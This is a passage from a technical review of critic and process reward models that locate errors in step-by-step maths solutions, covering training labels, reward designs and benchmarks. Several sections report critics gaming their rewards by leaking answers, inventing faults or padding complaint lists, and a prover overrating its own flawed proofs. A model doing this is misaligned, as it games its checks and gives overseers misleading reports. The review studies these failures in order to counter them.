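| 2 | (x + 2)² < 20 | (x + 2)² < 16 |
| 3 | x + 2 < √20, or about 4.47 | x + 2 < 4 |
| 4 | x can be 1 or 2, so the answer is 2 | Only x = 1 works, so the answer is 1 |

The last common point is the end of step 1. A model that compares the branches only has to notice that one has 20 where the other has 16. It might write, "Step 2 changes the bound from 20 to 16." If at least three of the ten revisions then reach the answer 2, the critique goes into the training set, paired with the failed solution. The trained critic must write such critiques without seeing a successful branch.

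The comparison is easy enough that the solver can write the critiques, so the method doesn't need a stronger model. But the last common point isn't always just before the first error. If the successful branch tests x = 1, 2 and 3 instead of factoring, the branches separate at step 2, even if the failed one makes its mistake at step 4. Both branches might also contain the miscopied bound, with the successful one restoring the 20 later. The last common point would then come after the first error, and the critique would probably identify a later step as the mistake. Hard labels have the same weakness when a rollout recovers from an error.

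On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B from 58.2% to 68.1% over four revisions, with most of the gain coming in the first. Liu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Critic | Accuracy with revisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.9 |
| Trained on all the critiques | 63.3 |
| Trained on the filtered critiques | 64.8 |
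| Also trained to score the whole solution | 68.1 |

The score determines whether the solver should revise its answer, and adding it helped more than filtering the critiques. The critic also raised accuracy by 9 points for InternVL2 8B, a solver that had produced none of the training data. These gains are all in final-answer accuracy, so they don't show how often the critic identified the first error.

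### Rewards for verdicts and revisions

Unlike imitating good critiques, reinforcement learning teaches a critic which of its own critiques work, if the reward measures the right thing. Let r(y) be 1 if the original solution y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define r(y′) the same way for the revised solution y′. Researchers have tried these four rewards.

| Reward | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
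| Verdict | 1 if the critic's verdict matches r(y), otherwise 0 | The critic can give false reasons for a right verdict |
| Revision | r(y′) | The critic can hand over the answer or get credit for the solver's own repair |
| Improvement | r(y′) − r(y) | A critique can earn credit in the same ways as under the revision reward |
| Correction | 1 for wrong to right, 0.2 for right to right, otherwise 0 | The critic can push the solver to change too many answers |

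In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the revision reward to train critics for programming problems, with a method called CTRL. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and CTRL calculates each critique's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1's training.

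Before this, the critic learned by supervised fine-tuning on critiques written with access to the test results. The table shows how each stage affected one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Before revision, 7.9% of the programs written by the solver, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, were correct. The breakage rate is the published share of programs that went from right to wrong, divided by the share that were right at first. The repair rate is the published share that went from wrong to right, divided by the share that were wrong at first.

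| Critic | Breakage rate b | Repair rate f | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38% | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 11% | 5.1% | 11.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the critic more helpful with incorrect programs but more harmful to correct ones. It may have learned to write as confidently as a model that had seen the test results. Reinforcement learning corrected this, and accuracy reached 16.2% after five rounds of revision. The critic also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds, although it had never worked with GPT-4o in training. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o gained more from the untrained critic.

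In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewards based only on the revision don't teach a critic to judge solutions. Critics trained with the revision or improvement reward became too conservative and encouraged the solver to keep its answers, including wrong ones. It makes sense that the two rewards had similar effects, because the improvement reward subtracts r(y), which is the same for every critique of a given solution and so doesn't change which critiques do better than others.

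The correction reward made critics too aggressive. A repair raises the reward by 1, but a breakage lowers it by only 0.2. For a solver that starts with 80% of its answers right, the critic's reward goes up as soon as the repair rate exceeds 0.8 times the breakage rate. Accuracy goes up only when the repair rate exceeds four times the breakage rate, so training can favour critiques that lower accuracy.

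Their solution was to train in two stages. The critic first learns from the verdict reward alone. In the second stage, it learns from this sum, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic:

reward = r(y′) + 0.2 × verdict reward

With Qwen2.5 7B as both solver and critic, accuracy on MATH was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with CTRL's method and 58.4% with the two-stage method. The critic's verdicts were right 71% of the time with CTRL's method and 85% with the two-stage method. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both verdicts and revisions, and reports that its critic could find the wrong step in a solution without being trained on step labels.

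*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives its critic +1 when feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Wu and colleagues expect the zero to discourage generic comments, since feedback that has no effect earns nothing. But a post is either sarcastic or not, so the solver can infer the right answer as soon as the critic says its answer is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, this part of the reward therefore doesn't show whether the critic explained anything.

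### Credit for an improved revision

A revision can improve a text for reasons unrelated to the critique, and a sound critique can fail because the model revising the text can't use it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in writing tasks, which have no answer key. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the same revising model, a judge model rated the critiques as better, but the revisions hardly improved on average. When they kept the critiques the same and used a larger model to revise, the text improved considerably more.

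The critic's reward is a judge's score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore. The judge receives the task, the first response, the critique and the revision. Before giving a score, it assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether it improves on that weakness, and whether everything still fits the original task. A critique gets little credit if the solver ignored it and improved something else.

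A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way helped more than an untrained one with 120 billion, and more than critics rewarded only for the quality of the critique or only for the quality of the revision. Kim and colleagues then trained the critic and the writer in turn, so that the critic could adapt as the writer improved. This raised the writer's score on WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing, from 72.3 to 76.7. The reward still depends on a judge model, so a critic could learn to write whatever that judge scores highly. In mathematics, researchers can check the revised answer against an answer key, but they would still need the judge's other questions to find out whether the critique caused the improvement.

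### Critiques that hand over the answer

The simplest way for a critic to earn a revision reward is to state the answer, which the solver can then copy without correcting its reasoning. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Critic-V, for often giving away the answer, and say that MMC's critic points out errors without doing so. However, in one of their own examples, the solver says that a function reaches its local maximum at x = 2, and the critic replies that it should be x = 3, which is the answer to the question.

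MMC makes such critiques likely because the model that writes the training examples is given the successful branch, and the filter favors any critique that leads the solver to the right answer. In the inequality example, correcting step 2 leaves the solver two more steps to work out. When the error is in the last step, the correction can be the answer itself, so no rule can ban every critique that contains the answer.

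*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It trains a model that rewrites questions to make them easier for a solver, and penalises rewrites that give the answer away:

reward = 1 if the solver's answer is right, otherwise 0 − λ × leak penalty

The penalty, weighted by λ, is 1 if the rewrite makes the right answer too much easier to predict. A judge model calculates the perplexity of the right answer before and after the rewrite, and the penalty applies if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a set limit. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gives it. If the rewrite raises the probability of "2" from 0.1 to 0.9, perplexity falls from 10 to 1.1, a ratio of 9.

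Developers could measure a critique in the same way, but they would have to set the limit carefully, since a good explanation also makes the right answer easier to predict. Even without such a penalty, they can look for revisions that change the final answer but not the faulty step.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic that only has to choose between "right" and "wrong" can guess correctly half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They gave models two answers to the same question and had them explain which was better. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model correctly preferred the first answer but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct. A human reviewer had preferred the first answer because the second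 contained historical errors.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct verdict, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, however, the models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because a numerical answer is hard to guess. An outcome reward that works well for training solvers may therefore work poorly for training critics.

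Their remedy is to compare the critic's main points with those in a human critique:

reward = 1 + λ × match if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The match is 1 if the overlap is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The overlap combines the share of the human's points that the critic found with the share of the critic's points that the human also made. Wang and colleagues avoided counting only the first share because it tended to make critics game the reward by listing as many complaints as possible. Leaving out trivial complaints before the comparison helped on average. Since human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without them.

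Models judged whether a critique was correct much less accurately when they had no human critique to compare it with. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time without a human critique and 86% with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% and 92% of the time. The sample is small, but a model evidently needs either a reference critique or training in judging critiques.

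Developers can also compare how often a critic reports errors with how often errors occur. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports that its critic called 23% of steps incorrect, close to an estimated true rate of 19.1%, and treats this as evidence against gaming. This check would expose a critic that accepts or rejects every step, but it doesn't test whether the flagged steps are the incorrect ones. A critic that flagged 23% of steps at random would pass, though only about a fifth of those steps would be incorrect.

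### A second judge for the reported faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. The critic, which they call a verifier, lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's score is s′ and the expert's is s, the basic reward is:

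score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier receives a reward of 1 for giving a fatally flawed proof a score of 0, and no reward for giving it a score of 1. It still receives a reward of 1 if it gives the right score but invents the faults. For example, if the inequality were a proof, a verifier that scored it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in step 1 would receive the full reward.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training data by grading the verifier's reports. Its grade then became part of the verifier's reward:

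reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The format reward is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 if not. Because the terms are multiplied, the report with the imaginary mistake in step 1 now gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives it a 0, even though its overall score was right. After this training, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. Part of the rise could reflect reports that match what this meta-verifier rates highly. The verifier could also still be rewarded for inventing a mistake if the meta-verifier misses it.

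The second judge also made it possible to label new proofs without people. The verifier checks each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every report of a fault. If enough reports with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

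Shao and colleagues used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs. When that model wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws, so they also rewarded it for honest self-assessment. For the hardest problems, the trained model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds.

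Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when a proof fell short, the model could usually identify the real faults. These scores come from the whole system and a lot of computation, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

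## Testing whether a critic finds the wrong step

Critics trained only on rollout labels often find the first error in an easy solution but usually miss it in a hard one. In the clearest test, one such critic located 62% of the first errors in grade-school problems and only 12% in olympiad-level ones. Critics do much better when their training also uses human labels or another model's judgement. Even so, all of them did worse than o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was only prompted to do the task.

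### The ProcessBench task

Most of these results come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 worked solutions to problems from four existing test sets. GSM8K supplies 400 cases, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH supply 1,000 each, with the last two reaching olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones that models make. Another model then divided each solution into steps of similar size, because some models start a new paragraph after every equation and others rarely do.

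The critic reads a problem and its numbered steps, then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. For the inequality, the only correct answer is step 2. Naming step 3 or reporting no error gets no credit.

Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had chosen the same step. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three labellers agreed. Even with a reference solution, the first three labellers had agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the set. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the subtlest errors.

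### Scoring flawed and sound solutions together

A critic can do well on flawed solutions by raising many alarms, or on sound ones by raising none. ProcessBench therefore measures the two accuracies separately and combines them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × flawed accuracy × sound accuracy ÷ (flawed accuracy + sound accuracy)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A critic that correctly locates the error in 40% of flawed solutions and reports no error in 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or 55%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. Because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower accuracy, a critic can't make up for missed errors by approving everything. A critic that always reports "no error" has an F1 of zero, since it is right on every sound solution but no flawed one.

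The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the four sources, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares the main sources of labels. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. They then tested each critic on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, a task in which a solver writes eight solutions to each problem and the critic picks one. The last two columns are percentages.

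| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows use the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap in F1 comes from the labels alone. The human labels gave the best result with less than a third as many solutions, all to MATH problems. The solutions in PRM800K also differ from Qwen's, so the labels may not explain all of that lead.

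Results differ greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. These are the percentages of flawed solutions in which each critic correctly located the error, and of error-free solutions that it accepted.

| Source of labels | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
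| Rollouts, Qwen data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| People, PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

On GSM8K, the critic trained on Qwen's rollout labels was the best of the four. On Omni-MATH, it wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct solutions and still found only 12% of the errors. A weak completer would have this effect. It can finish most grade-school problems but may fail to finish an olympiad problem from any step, even a correct one, so a critic trained on its labels learns to flag difficult steps whether or not they are wrong. The critic trained on Math-Shepherd's data, by contrast, approved nearly everything.

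### Keeping the labels that agree

The *Lessons* study reduced this noise with the filter described earlier, which drops a solution if a model judge, Qwen2.5 72B, and the rollouts place the first error at different steps. In the inequality example, the rollouts might place the error at step 3 because one of them recovered from the miscopied bound. If the judge chose step 2, the filter would drop the solution.

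After filtering the 860,000 solutions, the researchers repeated the process with 3 million and kept half. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, perhaps because a soft label below 1 penalises a sound step when the step after it is difficult.

The researchers also tried stricter rules for hard labels, requiring more than one of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct. Each stricter rule made the critic worse. This is surprising because, in the inequality example, a cut-off of one half put the error at the right step and the lenient rule put it one step too late. But across many hard problems, a high cut-off labels many correct steps as wrong, and that seems to do more harm than accepting some wrong steps.

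The critics the team finally released, trained on a dataset that was expanded and then filtered, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The judge scores only 61.2 when prompted to find errors, so even the smaller critic outperformed the model that helped label its training data. Filtering can't explain the whole difference, since the filtered version of the smaller dataset did only as well as the judge's labels, so the additional data probably mattered too. These critics are also only partly search-trained, because the judge could reject any label.

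### Right answers with wrong steps

In the best-of-8 column, the order of the critics nearly reverses. Qwen's rollout labels come first, and the human labels rank below both the rollout labels and the judge's labels. The differences are small, and a majority vote over the same eight solutions scored 66.2, better than any of the four critics. Although the rollout labels did no worse than the others here, they didn't produce a good selector.

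A critic's best-of-8 score may not reflect how well it finds wrong steps, because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. Suppose a solver miscopies the bound in step 2, restores the 20 in step 4 and reaches the correct answer, 2. Choosing this solution counts as a success. A critic that marks it down for step 2 may choose another candidate and lose the point, although it would get credit on ProcessBench for finding the error.

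Solutions that reach the right final answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of solutions with right final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. About a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions end in the right answer, so a critic that only guesses whether the answer is right will miss them.

The *Lessons* study tested critics on only these 521 cases. On average, the critic trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 3.8% of the errors, the one trained on human labels found 38.2%, and the released 7-billion-parameter critic found 53.9%. The average gives the seven GSM8K cases the same weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Rollout labels are especially weak here because a solution that recovered from its error shows that a rollout could recover too.

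The step scores gave another sign of the problem. To rate a whole solution, researchers usually multiply its step scores or take the lowest, so the lowest score largely decides the result. In several open critics, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these critics worked much like outcome reward models. For critics trained on rollout labels, selecting solutions by the last score alone also worked better than multiplying all the scores. This makes sense if each score estimates the chance of success, because the last estimate already accounts for the whole solution.

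A critic's ability to pick the best of several solutions depends little on its ability to locate the wrong step. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model reached 68.9% on best-of-8, almost level with the 69.3% of the process critic of the same size, but it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, where the process critic scored 78.3. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten critics choose among eight solutions and found that their scores were all within 0.8 points of one another, although the published ProcessBench scores of some of these critics range from 27 to 74.

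### Learning to locate errors from outcomes

Several papers from 2026 test whether training a critic with final answers helps it locate the wrong step better than training it with ordinary rollout labels. Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They labeled the same 80,000 solutions in different ways and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. Labels from eight rollouts per step gave an average F1 of 27.7. Adding a term for progress, the change in value from one step to the next, raised it to 36.6. Their own method, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, scored 34.6, or 36.8 with rollouts for the first step. When they replaced their labels after the first step with random numbers, the score fell to 18.7.

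The gain from using progress supports the argument that a drop in value is better evidence of an error than a low value. But the progress term came from a separate prover with its own rollouts, so the formula was not the only difference in the comparison.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, does not use rollouts. An ordinary reward model learns to score only finished responses. Nikulkov also trains the score at each earlier token to predict the model's final score and to stay close to the score at the next token. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as later numbers are correct. A version trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method on the same data and base model.

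In this design a score still estimates how well the response will end. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead model whether the reasoning currently contains an unresolved error. For each step, their critic predicts a break probability, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an earlier error. The chance that the reasoning is sound then follows from its previous value:

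new chance = old chance × (1 − break) + (1 − old chance) × repair

Suppose the chance that the solution is correct is 0.95 after step 1 of the inequality. If step 2 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.1, the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.10. A later step that restored the 20, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, would raise it to about 0.82, so a right answer can fit a solution that went wrong and recovered. Human labels train the chance at individual steps. A final answer directly trains only the last chance, but the training signal also reaches earlier steps because the last chance depends on every earlier break and repair.

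Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels, together with solutions that had only final-answer labels. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for an ordinary critic trained on step labels alone and 37.6 for one trained with the final-answer label copied onto every step. Without any step labels, their method scored 56.2, close to the ordinary critic. Removing those labels lowered its selection score by only 0.2 points. Final-answer labels can evidently teach a critic a good deal about where errors are, if the training method doesn't give every step the same label. These labels were unusually clean, though, because another reward model had helped to filter them.

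The critic that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without step labels or answers averages 48.4 across the four sources. Before this training, the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, averages 37.2 when its verdicts come from its raw probabilities for a plus or minus sign. That is a weak way to use the model, which averaged 52.2 in tests by Zheng and colleagues when it wrote eight critiques of each solution and took a majority vote. The unsupervised training therefore produced a critic that needs much less compute but does not surpass what its base model could already do with written critiques.

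### Reading ahead

An early step can be hard to judge before it is clear how the solution uses it. The critic in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads the later steps too, along with its own verdicts on earlier ones. For each step, it writes a four-part analysis of whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it serves the original problem, and whether its logic and arithmetic are right.

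The critic learned first from errors that a 235-billion-parameter model had inserted into solutions and analysed, then from hard cases in PRM800K, so it is not search-trained. It scored 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion. When the smaller version was tested after its first stage of training, removing the later steps lowered its score from 72.3 to 56.3.

Some of that benefit could come from seeing the final answer, since an answer that looks wrong suggests an error somewhere. Training may have encouraged the critic to use this shortcut. PRM800K stops at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had a model complete the flawed solutions, and they kept only completions with wrong answers. But the critic must have learned more than the shortcut, because the larger version found 72.5% of the errors on Omni-MATH, where about a third of flawed solutions still reach the correct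 answer.

Giving a critic the later steps takes little extra computation when the solution is already finished. When the critic guides a solver step by step, those later steps don't exist yet, so a model has to complete every candidate first. In the researchers' test, this raised the number of tokens by 72%.

The critic was also tested outside mathematics, on transcripts of agents doing household, shopping and general assistant tasks. The larger version of the critic named the earliest faulty step in 54% of cases. GPT-4.1 did so in 28% when prompted directly and 45% inside a system designed for this task.

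### Thresholds and unequal comparisons

| Critic | What it learned from | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, baseline | Rollouts | Qwen3 4B Base | 27.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, best version | Answer probabilities, rollouts for the first step | Qwen3 4B Base | 36.8 |
| Nikulkov | Final answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | A model's own probabilities | Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4 |
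| Gan and colleagues | Final answers and some human labels | Qwen3 4B | 65.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A large model's analyses and human labels | Qwen3 14B | 75.8 |

These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the critics started from models of different sizes and abilities and were trained on different solutions, in different amounts. Lee and colleagues' rollout baseline scored 27.7 and the Qwen team's scored 40.1, though both used eight rollouts per step. Comparisons within a paper are safer, provided that it includes the relevant competing methods. The ProcessBench table in *GPRM* leaves out the Qwen team's released critics, whose score of 78.3 from early 2025 is higher than either of the paper's own results.

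The same critic can get different scores when another team reruns it. Gan and colleagues reran Qwen's smaller critic and got 70.5, three points below the published figure. On MATH alone, they got 67.3, while the Qwen team had reported 77.6. Their own critic scored 71.5 on MATH, which is above the rerun score but below the one Qwen published.

A critic that outputs numbers also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Suppose it gives the four steps of the inequality scores of 0.9, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 puts the first error at step 2, 0.4 puts it at step 3, and 0.2 finds no error. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data uses labels that a critic wouldn't have in practice.

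Lee and colleagues chose thresholds this way for each dataset, so their scores are all somewhat optimistic, although the comparison between their methods remains reasonable. Zheng and colleagues tuned some critics' thresholds on the GSM8K part of the benchmark and applied them to the rest, and Nikulkov also tuned on GSM8K. This compromises only the GSM8K score, one of four, but a threshold that suits easy problems may work badly on hard ones. Gan and colleagues avoided the problem by using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Tuning is also common in related tests. Li and colleagues, who tested their critic on problems with images, picked for each model the single threshold that gave the best overall F1.

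### Prompted models near the ceiling

A general language model needs no threshold because it can read the solution and name the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same prompt in 2024. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview 71.5, and o1-mini 87.9. Reasoning models can work through a problem before judging the solution, whereas many trained critics score every step in a single pass.

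Small models gain much more from training. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 19.9 when prompted, while the critic the Qwen team trained from it scored 73.5. Trained critics still make sense for checking thousands of partial solutions cheaply, but their scores are no longer the best on this task.

Results for newer reasoning models are scarce. In November 2026, *GPRM* still listed o1-mini's two-year-old score as the highest. *LSR-Ben* (2026) compares trained critics with prompted models on logic and science as well as on ProcessBench. o1-mini already scored 93.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 82.4 on the Omni-MATH part. Current models are far stronger at mathematics, so the benchmark may barely distinguish them. At high scores, disagreements with the labels may also reflect mistakes by the labellers, who found the hardest problems difficult.

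The benchmark's solutions are also becoming outdated. They come from ordinary chat models, which seldom retract a step. A reasoning model working through a long chain may correct its first error a few lines later, so a critic would also have to recognise which errors are still unresolved.

### Planted errors and finer categories

*PRMBench* (2025) tests which kinds of fault a critic can recognise. It groups faults under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, which are split into nine narrower categories. A redundant step, for instance, is a fault of simplicity even if everything in it is true. Such a step would usually count as correct in ProcessBench. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, language models created the errors in PRMBench by altering solutions, and people then checked them.

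Most critics do worst on redundancy and circular reasoning in the scores that Zhang and colleagues compiled. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter critic scored 49.0 and 55.1 on these two categories but 71.0 on soundness. GPT-4o, o1-mini and most of the trained critics scored 99 or 100 on problems with several valid solutions, so that category hardly distinguishes them.

Critics can rank differently on the two benchmarks. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scores 87.9 and the smaller GPRM critic scores 74.3, but on PRMBench o1-mini scores lower, at 68.8 to 73.9. Lee and colleagues' critic trained on progress scores two points higher on ProcessBench than their critic trained on answer probabilities alone, but nine points lower on PRMBench.

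Planted errors may explain part of this. A model that inserts a mistake tends to leave the rest of the solution intact, so the altered step can stand out. In Tsui's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B corrected far more planted errors than natural ones. GPRM has an additional advantage on PRMBench because it was trained on errors that another model had inserted. But o1-mini's lower score shows that planted errors aren't easier for every critic. PRMBench also counts faults of style, which a critic looking for false statements has no reason to report.

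### Judging a critique by the revision

Locating an error is useful only if it helps someone fix the solution. *RealCritic* (2025) therefore judges a critique by whether the solution revised from it is correct. The benchmark uses five sets of open-ended mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. Models critique their own solutions in one setting, critique other models' solutions in a second, and repeat the process over several rounds in a third.

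The closed-loop test needs only an answer key, not human labels for the critiques. It also rewards critiques that lead to a correct revision, which ProcessBench does not measure. If a critic names step 2 of the inequality without noticing the problem with the 20, it gets full marks on ProcessBench, but the solver may repeat the error. A critic that wrongly blames step 3 fails on ProcessBench but passes the closed-loop test if the revision happens to restore the 20.

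A correct revision is therefore weak evidence that the critic located the error. As in critic training, the model can also ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch, or guess among the remaining options on a multiple-choice question. A critique has been shown to help only if the revision does better than a fresh attempt by the same model.

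## Using a critic to repair a solution

A program can use a critic's output in four ways. The first two revise an existing solution, the third chooses among finished solutions, and the fourth acts while the solver is still writing.

| Use | What the critic has to judge | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the flagged step and resample | Where the first error is | A late cut keeps the error |
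| Rewrite the whole solution | Whether the solution is wrong | The solver may spoil a right answer |
| Choose among independent solutions | Which complete solution is best | A wrong solution beats a right one |
| Steer each step during search | Which partial solutions can still succeed | The search drops every good path |

### The arithmetic of a repair

Cutting and resampling repairs a wrong solution only if the critic flags it, the cut removes the first error, and the solver continues correctly. With invented rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for these:

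repair rate = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Perfect flagging would raise the repair rate to only 0.30, compared with 0.40 for perfect cutting and 0.48 for perfect continuation. If the critic also flags 10% of right solutions and the solver then fails on a fifth of those, the breakage rate is 0.02. A solver that starts with 80% of its answers right would end with 83.2%.

An early cut does less harm than a late one, as in the inequality example. Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error at step 6, and the solver gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake.

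| Solver restarts at | Steps to write | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10 | 35% |
| Step 4 | 7 | 48% |
| Step 6 | 5 | 59% |
| Step 7 | 4 | 0% |

Cutting one step before the flagged step can help, because cutting too late leaves no chance of success. If the critic flags the right step 60% of the time, the one after it 25% of the time and the one before it 15% of the time, cutting at the flagged step succeeds 43% of the time, while cutting one step earlier succeeds 54% of the time. This margin is especially useful with critics trained on hard labels, because a lucky rollout moves the label to a later step.

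At 100 tokens per step, restarting a ten-step solution at step 6 takes 500 tokens, while a fresh solution takes 1,000. A critic that only outputs scores adds few tokens, but a written critique of 500 tokens would bring the total for restarting up to 1,000 as well.

Retries from the same cut also all keep the error if the cut fails to remove it. If the cut removes the error 60% of the time, six retries use 3,000 tokens and produce at least one right answer about 60% of the time, and further retries hardly help. Three fresh solutions use the same number of tokens and include a right one 73% of the time. In both cases, something still has to pick out the right answer.

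### GLoRe

*GLoRe*, by Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), is the most direct early test of using a search-trained critic for repair. They separated the decisions of when, where and how to revise a solution.

An outcome reward model can help with the first decision but is a poor guide to the second. It is trained on whether single solutions succeeded, so its score partway through a solution reflects how likely the current solver is to reach a correct answer. It can therefore give a low score to a sound step in a hard problem.

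Havrilla and colleagues train their stepwise model on hard labels, which they use to approximate the best achievable value of a solution prefix, meaning the chance of success if the best possible solver continued from there. If a weak solver succeeds even once in eight tries, the prefix can lead to the answer.

But the best possible solver could also retract any error, so on a literal reading the best achievable value would never fall. As with Math-Shepherd, the labels can locate errors only if the solver that writes the rollouts rarely retracts its steps.

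They then trained two revisers on data left over from training the critic. The global reviser takes the problem and a draft as input and was trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones. The local reviser also receives a mark at the first error. Its training examples pair a wrong solution with a successful rollout from just before that error, so it learns to keep the correct steps before the error and replace the rest. In use, the stepwise model places the mark.

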